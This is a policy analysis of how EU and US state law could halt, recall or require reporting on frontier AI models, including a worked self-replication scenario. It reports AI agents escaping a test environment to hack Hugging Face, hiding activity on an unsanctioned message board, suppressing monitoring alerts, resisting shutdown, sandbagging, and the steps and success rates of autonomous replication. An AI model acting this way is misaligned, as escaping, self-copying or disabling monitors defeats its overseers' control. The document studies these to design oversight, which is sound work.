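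The AI Office can open an investigation if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its data and seal its offices, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. It also has the general corrective powers of a market surveillance authority, which under EU product law include having a product destroyed or made inoperable.

A national authority that notices a danger in one of these products has to ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. One provision requires the authority to have "well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" a breach before asking, while another requires only "reason to suspect" one. An official who needed to act quickly would cite the lower threshold, but the wait of up to four months could matter more than which threshold applies.

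### From an alert to a recall

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission begin by demanding a model developer's documentation and any other information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", even if it does not suspect a breach.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also issue a warning, called a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Article 90* allows this when the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". Suspicion is a low standard, but the panel must be able to name the risk, so a general worry about future models would not be enough. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a majority of the panel's members must support the alert. The panel has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of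 AI Act transparency rules*, so an alert needs 31 votes.

Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may next evaluate the model, either to judge compliance when the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. These are large-scale risks from the most capable models, such as loss of control or help with cyberattacks. The AI Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need an alert from the panel.

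Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission's rights during an evaluation can include access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. No British or American power covered so far gives officials such direct access to the evidence.

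Finally, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- compliance with the Act's duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation
- mitigation of a risk, if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

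"Substantiated" means the Commission needs evidence, which here must come from the evaluation, while "concern" means it does not have to prove the harm will happen. Under the precautionary principle, EU courts also sometimes let authorities act before a risk is proved.

Article 93 requires serious and substantiated concern only for mitigation, so on a literal reading the Commission needs more evidence to demand a better filter than to demand a recall. One explanation is that the drafters saw recall as a way to enforce the Act's other duties, which is how a recital describes it. A court would probably treat recall as the last resort, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a recall isn't "necessary" if a filter would remove the danger. The Commission would then have to meet at least the test for mitigation and explain why mitigation would not be enough.

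The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. During talks with the AI Office, a developer may offer to take its own steps to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that commitment binding instead of ordering a measure.

The table puts the Act's tests roughly in order, from the weakest to the strictest.

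| What the official wants to do | Test |
|---|---|
| Ask a model's developer for additional information | "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" |
| Issue a scientific panel alert | "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk |
| Open an AI Office investigation of a system | "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance" |
| Start a national evaluation of a system | "sufficient reason to consider" that it presents a risk |
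| Halt a model temporarily | urgency, a risk of serious damage and a "prima facie finding of an infringement" |
| Demand mitigation from a model's developer | "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" |
| Order correction, withdrawal or recall of a system | a finding that it "does not comply" |
| Order measures against a compliant high-risk system | a finding that it "nevertheless presents a risk" |

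The Act does not rank these tests, and some of them measure different things. A breach of the rules may be easy to prove even when the danger is uncertain, and the reverse can also be true. The table omits recall of a model because "necessary and appropriate" does not specify how strong the evidence must be.

### How long it takes, and the interim measure

The Act sets no overall time limit between an alert and a recall. The AI Office must process an alert within two weeks, but if it asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel answers. The evaluation has no fixed length. Before ordering a measure, the Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. The Act takes this right from EU product law, according to another recital reproduced by Springlex.

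If the evaluation takes 30 days, which would be quick for a frontier model, a recall would take 58 days, including 14 days for the alert and 14 days for the developer's response. The Commission could save time by acting without an alert. If it also wants to impose a fine, it must send the developer preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

EU product law lets an authority skip the prior hearing when a measure is urgent, provided that it hears the company as soon as possible afterwards. The Commission's 2026 procedural rules go further by allowing interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission may order them "on grounds of urgency due to a risk of serious damage" to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects, and they can include keeping a model off the market. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of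 Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The interim measure is the EU's nearest equivalent to a summary order for models. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. Because a breach is still required, the measure would not be available if a developer complied with the Act and its model turned out to be dangerous anyway. Article 82 would cover a high-risk system in the same position.

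The rules also specify no maximum duration for an interim measure.

A developer could argue that the interim measure itself is unlawful. The Commission adopted its procedural rules under two provisions of the Act, one on conducting evaluations and one on the procedure for fines, and neither mentions a power to halt a model. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, provides for interim measures in the Act itself. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the procedural rules only set out when it may do so quickly. This answer is reasonable, but the interim power would be safer from challenge if it were in the AI Act itself.

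A developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts in Luxembourg. The challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so the model would stay off the market unless a judge ordered otherwise.

### Serious incidents and reporting deadlines

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

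- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- infringement of duties under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

All four are harms that have already happened. Unlike some American incident definitions, this one does not mention loss of control, so it does not cover an AI system that copies itself without causing any of these harms.

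Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority, or to the AI Office for systems it supervises. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case by a fixed deadline. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days.

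The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets the missing deadlines. Independent experts wrote this voluntary code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can follow it to show they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Its deadlines closely match those in Article 73, with one important addition.

| What happened | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, models with systemic risk |
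|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm in the Article 3(49) definition | 15 days | 15 days |

The reporting period under the Code starts when the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

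Under Article 73, unlike under California's reporting law, a report can lead to a halt. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report about a high-risk system, and these can include withdrawal or recall if the system presents a serious risk. Article 55 has no equivalent for models, so the AI Office would have to start the ordinary procedure to halt one.

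### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal information requests in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

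Some of the requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but these requests about models were binding despite their title, because Article 91 has no such category and under it the developer "shall supply" what the Commission asks for.

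After several incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke their limits, a journalist asked the Commission on 11 September whether the Act gave it any means to respond. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to the AFP report quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself.

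In October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which reported her remarks, noted that the information requests do not establish that any company broke the law.

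Virkkunen's confidence depends partly on which model is involved. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, so the Commission would struggle to find even a prima facie infringement involving one of those models today.

### The replication case under the AI Act

Suppose first that the developer sells access to the model in Europe, so the Act applies even if the company is in California. In stage one, experts disagree about whether the model copied itself to rented servers. Nobody has suffered one of the four harms, so there is no serious incident under Article 3(49). A developer that has signed the Code must still report within five days if it thinks a serious breach of this kind is reasonably likely.

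The Commission can investigate before it knows whether the copy exists. It can demand the developer's records under Article 91, and an evaluation could give it access to the infrastructure that hosts the original. It therefore doesn't need the logs to justify demanding them, as the British minister would. But disputed logs alone would be weak evidence for an interim measure. The Commission would need signs of an infringement, such as evidence that the developer had neglected its duty under Article 55 to protect the weights.

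In stage two, investigators have confirmed the copy, and the case against the developer is much stronger. The escape suggests a security failure, and an evaluation showing that the model can attack hospitals would support a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission could order the developer to suspend its European service, immediately if necessary. The American order of June 2026 became a worldwide halt, but this one need not, because a developer can usually tell which country a user is connecting from.

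However, suspending the service would leave the copy running. Articles 91 to 93 apply to the model's developer, not to a company that only rents out servers. The Commission therefore cannot use them to make the hosting company disconnect the copy, even if the copy is in Germany. German authorities would need a power under their own law to order that.

By stage three, the copy is disrupting hospitals and payment systems. If patients die or suffer serious harm, that is clearly a serious incident. If the disruption only delays payments, the developer could argue that it is not "irreversible" and that the two-day deadline does not apply. The Commission can easily show urgency and a risk of serious damage, but its order would still bind only the developer.

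These powers may not cover a model that its developer has used only internally. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU. The article also excludes research, testing and development before release. According to a recital, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

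An escape would not bring the model under the Act either, because placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission could therefore have no power over the model at any of the three stages, even while it was attacking hospitals in Europe. The incidents that led to Regnier's warning involved models breaking out of test environments. If such a model has never been on the European market, it cannot be withdrawn or recalled from it.

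The Commission could reply by citing its 2025 guidelines, which treat later versions that a developer builds from the same original training run as part of one model's life cycle. An internal version of a released model might therefore be covered. The Commission could also point out that Article 55 requires developers to address risks arising from a model's development, as well as its sale or use. Both arguments are weaker for an entirely new model that no customer has used.

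## Incident definitions in US state frontier AI laws

The EU's definition of a serious AI incident leaves out loss of control. Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois include it in their definitions, but use those definitions only to determine what developers must report. Legislators who want to create a power to halt AI systems may borrow the same wording as a trigger, in which case it would also determine which events could justify a halt.

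### What counts as a critical safety incident

California acted first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changing or copying of them, if this results in death or bodily injury
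- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour

A developer whose model weights are stolen therefore normally has no incident to report until someone is injured, even if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable American model. Any bodily injury is enough, however minor. Loss of control, which the Act does not define, has the same injury requirement.

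Only deception can count as an incident before any harm occurs, for example if a model edits its activity logs to hide an outside connection from the developer's engineers. The model must deceive its own developer, so deceiving a customer or another company does not count.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model doing one of three things:

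- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Because the damage must come from a "single incident," a hundred separate attacks that each cause $20 million in damage would not reach the threshold, even though they total $2 billion, unless a court treated them as one incident.

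A risk materialises when the feared event happens, so harm from a materialised catastrophic risk most naturally means harm on that full scale. This part of the definition matters mainly for misuse. A developer would have to report an attack in which a terrorist used an ordinary chatbot account to help make a weapon and killed 60 people, even though nobody had stolen the weights or lost control of the model.

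### Deadlines and penalties in the three states

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's wording. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May version of the bill, cover the same four kinds of incident as California's law. Illinois's governor signed the final law on 6 July, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in California and New York.

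| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
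| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York and Illinois give developers less time to report an incident than California does, and the reporting period also starts earlier. In California, a developer that is still investigating whether its model caused an injury can argue that it has not yet "discovered" an incident. In New York and Illinois, the period starts once the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

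The 24-hour rule has a gap in all three states because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If a model has escaped and could shut down a hospital tomorrow, but has hurt nobody and did not deceive its developer, the developer has no incident to report.

In California and New York, every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For these developers, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

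New York's original definition was much broader. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that developers would have had to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to its weights or autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. The March amendment replaced that definition with California's before it took effect. It also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

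### What would turn the definition into a trigger

California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may pass them to the Governor, the state legislature or the federal government. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report or breaks its own published safety framework, but SB 53 provides only for a financial penalty. Neither SB 53 nor the incident-reporting provisions in New York and Illinois give anyone the power to order a model offline.

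New York has one rule that resembles a licence. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its owners, addresses and contact people. The rule does not depend on whether the model is dangerous, and a developer must receive notice and a hearing before being penalised for a missing statement.

California can act faster against another kind of AI, driverless cars. In November 2026 its motor vehicle department ordered Waymo's cars off freeways with immediate effect after a series of traffic violations, according to Lansing (2026), *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*.

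A legislature would have to add the other parts of a halt power to give the state similar authority over frontier models. A simple version might let the head of the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model for 72 hours on reasonable grounds to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred or is about to occur, with a court hearing within that time. The official would also need access to the developer's logs, because the developer currently decides whether an incident has occurred, and its report need only include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident and whether it involved internal use.

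The definition would also need to change. An official who had to wait for a bodily injury might act too late. The official could also halt a model after a minor injury, such as a sprained wrist, even if it posed no further danger. A better trigger would depend on how likely and how serious future harm is.

### Testing the definition on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an isolated environment. The models reached the internet and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

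METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and acknowledged that its agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

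SB 53 can cover an unreleased model, provided that its training exceeded the computing threshold. If these models did, three of the four kinds of incident are still fairly easy to rule out:

- **Access to weights:** the attack caused no known death or injury, so it would not qualify even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights.
- **A materialised catastrophe:** the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the listed activities, but there is no sign of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
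- **Loss of control:** OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but this caused no known death or injury.

Deception is harder to rule out. The attack on a real company is good evidence of increased catastrophic risk. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive it. The main question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI at all. Using stolen credentials may have deceived Hugging Face, but Hugging Face was not the developer. Escaping through a software flaw is not obviously deceptive. The unsanctioned message board is better evidence of deception if the agents used it to hide their activity from OpenAI's monitoring.

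*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the breach fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. That is probably right, but the deception part of the incident definition makes it less certain.

A separate discovery may fit the definition better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so deceptively, outside a test, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have had to report it.

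### Whether the bar is too high

Advocates of stricter regulation want California to lower its threshold to cover incidents like this breach, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". SB 53's separate whistleblower provisions already contain some broader wording, under which unauthorised access to weights can count as a critical safety incident if it causes property damage, even if nobody is hurt.

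OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. In August it proposed that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. Constantin reports that OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, but it might not cover a model that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring or copied itself to servers it had rented.

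One argument for a high bar is the burden that reporting places on companies. In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, because he feared it would restrict innovation at large AI companies. But that bill would have required outside audits and a kill switch, which are much heavier burdens than a short report.

A stronger argument is that officials could receive too many reports. OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If every developer had to report every such failure within days, officials might overlook the dangerous ones, and companies might run fewer difficult tests. The state could reduce this problem by accepting periodic summaries of failures that stayed inside the test environment and requiring fast reports only when a model reached someone else's computers.

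### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the breach. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community. Neither claim requires a critical safety incident under SB 53. The Act also expressly preserves other legal duties and remedies, so OpenAI cannot defend itself just by showing that it had nothing to report.

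The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

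Bonta is seeking financial penalties, OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders requiring the company to change its practices. The lawsuit is the closest the three states have come to a halt order in responding to AI incidents, because a judge could order OpenAI to stop unsafe testing. But the state would have to persuade a judge, and it sued four months after the breach. California's proposed shutdown power would let officials act without waiting for a court.

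According to the Iowa Attorney General, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI and said its failures posed an "imminent risk of substantial harm".

### The replication case under the state laws

In stage one, experts disagree about whether the model copied itself to rented servers. Nobody has suffered an injury, so the developer probably has nothing to report in any of the three states unless the logs suggest that the model deceived it. New York and Illinois require only a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred, but a copy alone is not such an incident. In California, the 15 days might not start until the developer had resolved the doubt.

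By stage two, investigators have confirmed the copy, but it has done no damage. The developer has lost the weights and control of the model, yet neither loss is reportable without an injury. If the model falsified logs to hide the transfer, the developer must report the deception, and must do so within 24 hours if the copy poses an imminent risk to life. If the model used a connection that nobody was monitoring, the developer may have no duty to report, even though the copy is just as dangerous. Under the EU's voluntary code, the developer would have to report the self-copying within five days in both cases.

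In stage three, the copy is disrupting hospitals and payment systems. If a patient dies or is injured because of the disruption, the developer must report it, and the 24-hour deadline applies if more patients are in imminent danger. If the copy disrupts only payments, the developer has to report it only if the damage exceeds $1 billion or there was also deception. The hosting companies have no duty to report unless they are frontier developers themselves. Once officials receive a report, they can warn hospitals and pass the information to the federal government, but they need another legal power to disconnect the copy.

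## Autonomous replication and other behaviours as legal triggers

In California, New York and Illinois, a developer that loses control of a frontier model may not have to report it until somebody is hurt. A legislature could avoid this by making the model's behaviour itself the trigger. Such a rule is called a behavioural red line, and the World Economic Forum (2025) gives unauthorised self-replication as an example.

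A behavioural red line would work in a similar way to drink-driving law. The police can arrest a driver who is over the alcohol limit without proving that he would have crashed, because the legislature has already decided that driving over the limit is too dangerous. An official would likewise have to prove what the AI system did, but would not have to wait for deaths or predict them.

### From Beijing to the United Nations

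The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists from China and the West. An early IDAIS statement, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, recommended red lines that would "mandate immediate termination" of an AI system, including all its copies, if it crossed them.

IDAIS scientists agreed on five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers self-copying and self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deception of designers or regulators. Senior Chinese officials who met the scientists expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

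Under the first red line, an AI system should not be "able to" copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The words "able to" make this a limit on capability, so a laboratory test could show a breach before the system had copied itself. The red line on power-seeking instead concerns a system's actions. The statement also puts the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines.

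The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it. The call does not specify any red lines, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* notes. The call's organisers separately offer examples, including bans on systems that can replicate without human authorisation and on systems that people could not immediately terminate after losing control of them.

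Governments have responded with general principles at most. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US rejects any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The next day China's ambassador called for emergency response mechanisms (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "line in the sand" made up of four guardrails, one of which is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He did not name a behaviour that would require a shutdown. He hopes for an agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, after the Global Call's deadline. In the US, the pending AI Kill Switch Act does list specific behaviours.

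### How researchers measure replication

An AI system has to take four steps to replicate and survive. An investigator could observe each step, but each can have an innocent explanation.

| Step | Innocent explanation | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining computing resources | An agent rents a server for its assigned work | The cloud company and the payment company |
| Copying the weights | An engineer makes a backup | The developer |
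| Running the copy | A service adds capacity for more users | Whoever controls the computer |
| Persisting | Software restarts after a fault | Whoever controls the computer |

The UK AI Security Institute tests for autonomous replication abilities with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. In one task, a model must buy computing power from a cloud provider. In another, it must pass the identity checks that financial services run on new customers.

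The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. The leading models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the computers running them. The institute cautions that the tasks are simpler than real conditions and reports no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

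A model that averages 60 per cent on separate tasks would not necessarily replicate 60 per cent of the time. If it has a 60 per cent chance at each of the four steps and must complete them all, its chance of success on one attempt is 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a failed one may alert defenders, but a system that usually fails could still be dangerous.

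Tests in 2026 combined the steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the research group Palisade had AI agents break into other computers and start working copies there, which then did the same. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. But the computers had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought a real company would notice such large files being copied across its network.

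In October 2026 Anthropic published tests of much smaller models, which are easier to move. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* (Gupta, 2026) reports that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do many of the steps of replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. When Anthropic removed some security steps, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from start to finish. Anthropic predicted that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in this (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026).

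Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of 19 earlier studies. They rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two replication studies they assessed had conflicting results. Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the Palisade and Anthropic tests. They also warn that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without acting irresponsibly. A legislature that waits for realistic tests may therefore wait indefinitely.

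These results are a reason to base the trigger on actual copying rather than on the ability to copy. Some models can already copy themselves in simplified tests, so a law worded like the Beijing statement might let officials halt them immediately. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems did not consistently show such abilities in ordinary use.

An experiment at Fudan University in China shows how much the wording of a trigger matters. Two models made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of ten trials, and the researchers announced that AI had "surpassed" the red line. But the models had been told to copy themselves, as SoylentNews notes. The researchers have a reasonable argument under the Beijing wording, because the models needed no human assistance. They would not have one under a law against unauthorised copying, because the researchers themselves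 had asked for the copies.

### A sample definition

A statute might define the trigger like this:

> A replication event occurs when an AI system starts a working copy of itself, or another AI system that continues its activity, on a computer outside its authorised environment, unless both the system's lawful operator and the computer's owner or lawful user approved this in advance. The operator's approval must state how many copies may run and where. An attempt occurs when the system, without approval from both, sends model weights to such a computer or begins installing an AI system on it.

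The definition has to exclude ordinary copying. Online services start extra copies of a model when demand rises, often automatically. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as copying "without human supervision", and in one of its tests an agent has to balance demand in this way. A law that used that wording might cover a chatbot service that was only responding to heavy traffic. The sample definition excludes this copying, provided that the operator has set limits in advance and the system stays within them.

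A user might also give an agent very broad permission. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes systems that could earn money to pay for and extend their own operation. If a user tells such an agent to keep itself running by any means, its copies arguably have human authorisation. Under the sample definition, blanket permission does not count, because nobody has approved a particular place or number of copies. The definition could also cover a hobbyist's agent that rents one extra server, which is a good reason to give the official milder options than a shutdown.

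Copying is harder to classify when a person directs it. A criminal who orders an agent to spread through other people's computers has authorised the copying, but the result may be as dangerous as a loss of control. The sample definition covers this case because the computers' owners have not agreed to the copying. It does not cover a thief who copies the weights himself, because the AI system did not do the copying, so the statute would need a separate trigger for stolen weights.

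Researchers must be able to study replication without risking a halt order. The sample definition protects them by treating an isolated test network as an authorised environment. This protection ends if the system escapes the network, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. An exemption for anything that happens "during testing" would have been too broad, because it would have covered that incident.

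If the definition includes attempts, an official can act before a copy is running, but many failed attempts will be harmless. The definition therefore begins with the transfer of weights or the installation of an AI system, and excludes renting a server, which agents may do for legitimate reasons. The statute could also limit the response to an attempt, for example to a 72-hour suspension and an order to preserve the logs.

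Some agents might spread without copying any weights. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes agents that copy their instructions and software but keep using a commercial model over the internet. The sample definition covers them because the new agent continues the old one's activity. They should be easier to stop, because the company that runs the model can cut off their access.

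Even a good definition is of little use if only the developer knows that the weights were transferred. Inc. Russia reports that the AI Security Institute warned the Prime Minister in November that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, and that outsiders often cannot check whether the companies are managing the risks. METR has studied the danger of rogue AI deployments inside four large companies, but according to Wiblin it did so in collaboration with them. A statute could require developers to record every transfer of weights and hand over the records on demand. It could also follow the Beijing statement's approach to the burden of proof and presume that a transfer was unauthorised if the developer cannot explain it.

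### Resisting shutdown and deceiving monitors

A law against resisting shutdown should not depend on whether a system wants to survive. Uuk and colleagues discuss a study that placed 16 models in crisis scenarios where they faced shutdown. Some models acted to preserve themselves, but they sometimes justified this by citing their value to the organisation. The scenarios also made harmful action the only way for the models to achieve their goals. A court would struggle to identify a motive from such evidence.

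The legal trigger could instead be that the system blocked, delayed or reversed an authorised instruction to stop. It would need an exception for features the operator had installed, such as hospital software that switches to a backup when a server goes down. As with replication, a test that stayed inside its authorised environment would not count.

Deception is even harder to define without referring to intention. The AI Security Institute looks for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test to hide what it can do. The institute found that its monitors sometimes mistake honest errors for sandbagging. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest sessions, a developer that checked a million of them would get 10,000 false alarms, too many for each to justify a halt order.

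A better trigger would cover specific acts, such as disabling monitoring or altering logs without permission. It would cover the OpenAI agents' suppression of monitoring alerts. Unlike California's incident definition, it would not require an official to prove deception or a higher catastrophic risk. But it would miss a model that misled its overseers only through its answers.

### Whether the law should use a bright line

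The main advantage of a bright-line rule is speed. Once an official has proved that a model copied itself without permission, she does not have to estimate whether the copy will attack a hospital that week. Developers also know in advance what could lead to an order, which they did not know when the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026.

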